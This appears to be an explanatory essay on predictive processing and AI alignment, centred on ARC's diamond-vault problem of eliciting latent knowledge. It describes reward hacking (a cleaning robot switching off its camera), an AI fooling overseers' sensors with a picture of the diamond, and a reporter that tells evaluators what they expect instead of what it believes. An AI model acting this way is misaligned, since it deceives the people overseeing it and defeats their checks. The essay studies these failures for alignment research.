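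Filan asks why someone who expects to see their hand holding a cup doesn't just look at a photograph of that. Kulveit answers that a still photograph wouldn't fit the person's wider model of the world, though a convincing enough illusion might work. In the rubber-hand experiments, an experimenter touches a visible fake hand and the person's hidden real hand at the same time, and people start to react to the fake hand as if it were their own. The illusion depends on sight and touch agreeing. A picture would much more easily satisfy the predictions of a robot with one camera and no sense of touch.

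### The dark room

An agent whose only goal is to avoid prediction errors should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there, because its surprisal, −ln p(input), would be low. If the agent gives each moment's input in the room a probability of 99%, the surprisal is 0.01, compared with 1.61 on a busy street, where it might give the next input a probability of only 20%.

Defenders of the theory answer that animals also make predictions about their own bodies. After a day in the room, the agent is hungry. If its fixed prediction of being well fed gives such hunger a probability of one in 1,000, the hunger adds a surprisal of 6.9. Going out for food is then the better way to avoid surprise. *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind* (Van de Cruys, 2017) similarly grounds predictive processing in homeostasis, the body's regulation of its own condition.

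The agent leaves the room only because of the added prediction about food. Kulveit says that without something like it, the theory describes a system that explores a little and then makes its surroundings more predictable. A participant in the forum discussion *Multi agent minds and AI alignment* also thought the theory has trouble with motivation and needs "special priors" to describe people. An AI has no evolved body to supply these priors, so they would have to come from its designers or its training.

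### Would a predictive agent copy human decency?

Ratoff (2021), in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?*, hopes that ordinary learning would supply good ones. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A predictive agent learns and acts so as to reduce its prediction errors.
2. Most of the human behaviour it learns from is decent, and none of it includes taking over the world.
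3. The agent will therefore come to expect decent behaviour, and will produce it to make the expectation true.
4. So a highly intelligent agent of this kind would pose little threat.
5. Future general AI will be of this kind, because people choose to build it that way, because that is the easiest way, or because no other way works.

The argument appeals to Ratoff partly because it doesn't rely on everyone having good intentions. "Bad actors" might ignore any agreement to build only AI that shares our values, but he thinks AI agents of this kind would acquire moral motives whatever motives they started with.

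An agent might watch 100 people find a lost wallet and see 90 of them hand it in. If it then finds a wallet itself and expects to do as they did, handing it in has a surprisal of −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and keeping it has a surprisal of −ln 0.1 = 2.30, so the agent takes the less surprising action and hands it in.

The third step assumes that the agent counts itself as one more person in an ordinary situation. A very powerful AI might instead predict what people do when nobody can stop them, and absolute rulers have behaved worse than people who find wallets. The claim about starting motives is also hard to reconcile with active inference. If goals are predictions that evidence doesn't change, a bad actor could build in a harmful goal, and watching decent people wouldn't remove it.

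The AI researcher Beren Millidge replied in 2022 that the first four steps are largely right but the fifth is wrong. An agent that only reduces errors in predicting human behaviour imitates people. It might recognise a way to take over the world, but it would be very unlikely to try, because people in its data hardly ever do. It would also act much like an average person, but developers want AI to do useful things that people can't, so Millidge expected them to give it goals of its own.

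He added that a predictive design is compatible with any goal. Its errors can be differences between the expected and actual input, or between the actual world and the one the designer wants. Any set of preferences can be rewritten as a prediction, for example with the softmax rule from the flower-bed example, using values instead of costs. If an office full of paper clips has a value of 5 and an ordinary office has a value of 0, the predicted probability of the paper-clip office is e⁵/(e⁵ + 1) = 0.993. An agent that held this prediction fixed would try to fill the office with paper clips.

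Both men were partly right about how developers now train language models. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. This comes close to Millidge's imitator, although the model lacks the separate error signals of predictive processing. The result is still useful, because a model that can imitate what lawyers, doctors and programmers write has a wider range than the average person. Developers then train the model further by rewarding success at tasks, as Millidge expected, so Ratoff's reassurance applies at most to the first stage. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that developers will probably train increasingly powerful models that take unintended actions to succeed at a task, or to appear to.

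Kulveit suggests a reading of the later training that is more favorable to Ratoff. On this reading, training a chatbot to be helpful partly fixes in place its predictions about what a helpful assistant would say, and the chatbot then acts by making those predictions come true. Filan objects that people could undo the safety training of very large models for under $100. A prediction so cheap to remove can't be as basic to the model as body temperature is to an animal.

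### The loop that language models lacked

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) concluded that language models fit active inference except in one respect. Like a brain in the theory, a model learns to generate its own input, in this case text, by reducing its errors. It also acts, because people publish its answers, carry out its plans and feed its output into other software. The exception was that models lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the result, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year and little of what the previous generation had caused entered the training data.

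They expected this difference from living things to fade, and so thought it less fundamental than Pezzulo and colleagues do. They described three ways to close the loop, from slowest to fastest:

- The next model trains on web pages that contain the last one's output.
- Developers fine-tune a model on its conversations with users.
- The model updates continually from its own outputs and people's responses.

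They predicted two consequences. The first was more self-awareness. Someone whose only input was dozens of security-camera feeds would struggle to tell which person on the screens was them. They could look for someone with their hair colour, but waving a hand would be quicker.

The second was a drive to change the world to fit the model's predictions, even if no developer intended it. If a model generates the name "lantern beetle" for a newly discovered insect and enough websites copy it, the name becomes a correct prediction for the next model. Training then strengthens whatever produced the name. Prediction error falls because the text changed, and this can happen without the model wanting anything.

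Filan pointed out that a language model reads back each token it writes, which looks like a closed loop. Kulveit agreed that it is one while the model is running, but compared it to short-term memory that never gets stored. He also suspected that a system trained almost entirely by passive prediction would have difficulty learning deep models of cause and effect afterwards.

### How far agents have closed it

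By 2026, an AI agent's actions affect its later inputs within a task almost by definition. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a single call to a model by this loop. For example, a coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and edits the code.

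The feedback usually goes into the text the model is working from and doesn't change its weights. It affects the weights when developers later train the model on records of its attempts. This is slower than adding feedback to the text, but much faster than waiting for online accounts of those attempts to enter the next generation's training data. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) describes a method that updates an agent's weights during the task, using the text of its own interactions. The method improved results on SWE-bench Lite, a test of fixing software faults, by up to 4.9 points.

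That method is also risky because the model learns from text it helped to write. Successful attempts kept producing new content, while failed ones became repetitive early and stayed that way, so the method gives repeated text less weight. The repetition somewhat resembles the dark room, since repeated text is easy to predict. But language models also get stuck repeating themselves when they aren't learning as they run, so the repetition is weak evidence of a drive towards predictable input.

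Christiano writes that AI systems are already fully aware that they are being evaluated, which fits the self-awareness that Kulveit and colleagues expected. This doesn't show that acting caused the awareness, because models can also learn about themselves by reading. Kulveit mentions that models from other companies often identified themselves as ChatGPT, presumably because so much online text about chatbots was about ChatGPT. Rewards similarly complicate the second prediction, because if an agent changes its surroundings to pass a test, the reward for passing is enough to explain it. A fair test would need an agent that acts and learns from the results but receives no reward.

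### Does sharing values depend on what a system is made of?

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that a digital system can't value anything, however it learns. By deep alignment he means similarity in what motivates a system, rather than in how it behaves. In a brain, he says, random fluctuations in the cells are also variations in what the animal believes and wants. A digital computer works only if its hardware suppresses such fluctuations, so that every transistor reads clearly as 0 or 1.

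Kiefer thinks this matters because living things have a basic tendency towards variety, or entropy, within the limits set by their bodies. This tendency leads them to explore, and even to revise their own deepest goals, whereas a simulated agent can't go beyond its program. He expects such agents to exploit their rewards, and repeats the well-known example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded when its sensors register no mess, and so may switch off its camera.

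But the fault seems to lie in the robot's reward rather than its chips. A robot with noisy, brain-like hardware that was rewarded in the same way would gain just as much by switching off its camera. Kiefer could reply that a living agent has no such fixed reward and might turn the camera back on out of curiosity. Yet people have the physical make-up he asks for, and some become addicted to drugs that directly stimulate the brain's reward system. Kiefer discusses this and calls it a pathology in humans, so he concedes that the right hardware doesn't prevent it.

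Kiefer himself raises another difficulty, which is that his account makes plankton deeply aligned with human beings. He doesn't think this refutes the account, but he grants that agreement on particular values also depends on culture, learning and probably acting at a similar scale. So even if he is right, a care home choosing a robot would learn very little from knowing that its hardware was suitable.

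### The guarded vault

A more capable system could leave its camera on and change what the camera shows. In the ARC report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that holds a diamond. An AI runs the vault's locks, traps and other devices. Its predictor takes in pictures from the vault's camera and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for the plan whose predicted video that model rates highest.

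Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. Suppose one plan locks the doors and has a 95% chance of leaving the diamond in view. Another lets a thief take the diamond but puts a lifelike picture of it in front of the camera, and has a 99% chance of showing a diamond. A search that picks the plan most likely to show a diamond on the video will choose the second.

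The AI can find this plan only because it perceives well. To predict the video correctly, its predictor has to account for the picture in front of the lens, since otherwise it would predict an empty pedestal. Better perception therefore makes this failure easier when the goal concerns only what the camera shows.

Adding cameras that watch one another would help, much as touch helps people detect a false hand. Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable system might fool every sensor. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

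They would rather ask the AI whether the diamond is still there, so they add a reporter, a part that answers questions using what the predictor has inferred about the scene. They train the reporter on scenes they understand well and hope it will also answer correctly about scenes they don't.

Two quite different reporters could come out of this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's view of the scene into words. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, and says that. Asked whether the diamond is on its pedestal, they would answer as follows:

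| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a picture in front of the lens | Diamond | No | Yes |

If the training scenes include only the first two kinds, both reporters get every answer right, so we can't tell from their scores which one we have. Labelling mistakes can make training favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 scenes out of 1,000, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990.

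The paired-picture test for vision-language models, which changes one fact and checks whether the answer changes, doesn't solve this. A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses a pair of worlds, one where the diamond is safe and one where a hacked camera makes it look safe. It would reward reporters whose answers change with what is really happening. The human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds because the pictures are identical. But that also means people who go by the pictures can't tell which answer is correct in which world. They could reward a reporter for giving different answers, but those answers might not be honest.

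### What feedback can't guarantee

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding clearly why the problem is hard. The clearest recent result on why it is hard comes from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which proved that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee that the system is honest.

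They define an honest answer as the one that the system itself considers most probable, given what it observes:

P(answer | observations) ≥ P(any other answer | observations)

One of their examples is a system that answers questions about the weather from a weather station's readings. The wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", and the system learns about the fault. If it works out from the other readings that there is a 70% chance of wind, the honest answer is "windy", because wind is more likely than not. If the day is in fact calm, that answer is honest but false. An evaluator who trusts the gauge would reward "no wind" every time.

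Friedl and colleagues prove that if such an evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system will learn to give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce a system that gives the evaluator's answers, unless something besides performance favours an honest system.

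The second result shows what may happen, but not how likely it is. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, because the predictor already represents what is going on and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer. The theorem doesn't contradict this, but it means that good behaviour in training can't confirm it.

The proof also assumes that people and the system describe the world with the same set of variables. In the vault example, the predictor might track what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as in the vault, in the thief's bag or out of the country. Translating between these descriptions is easy, but Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer from a system without concept alignment if the question is about something that has no counterpart in its model of the world.

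To get around the limits of feedback, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good its evaluator is, from poor to good, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal one. This encourages the model to distinguish what is true from what a poor evaluator would accept. But no ideal evaluator exists to train it with, so the method relies on the model to extrapolate correctly from the evaluators it was trained with, and it might instead answer as if for a very careful human.

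The theorem doesn't cover methods that look inside a model, which may encode information that it doesn't report. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), for example, a model's activations contained the user's gender, although the model denied knowing it when asked. The researchers could check this finding because they already knew the secret, whereas nobody outside the system knows that the diamond has gone from the vault.

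ARC's current plan also involves looking inside the network. ARC aims to explain step by step why a network behaves as it does in training, and to use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere. Christiano thinks such explanations could also help define goals in terms of what causes an observation. For the vault, this would mean rewarding a picture of a diamond only when a diamond causes it in the usual way. ARC hasn't worked on this part much recently, because Christiano expects the main obstacle to be finding the explanations at all. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.
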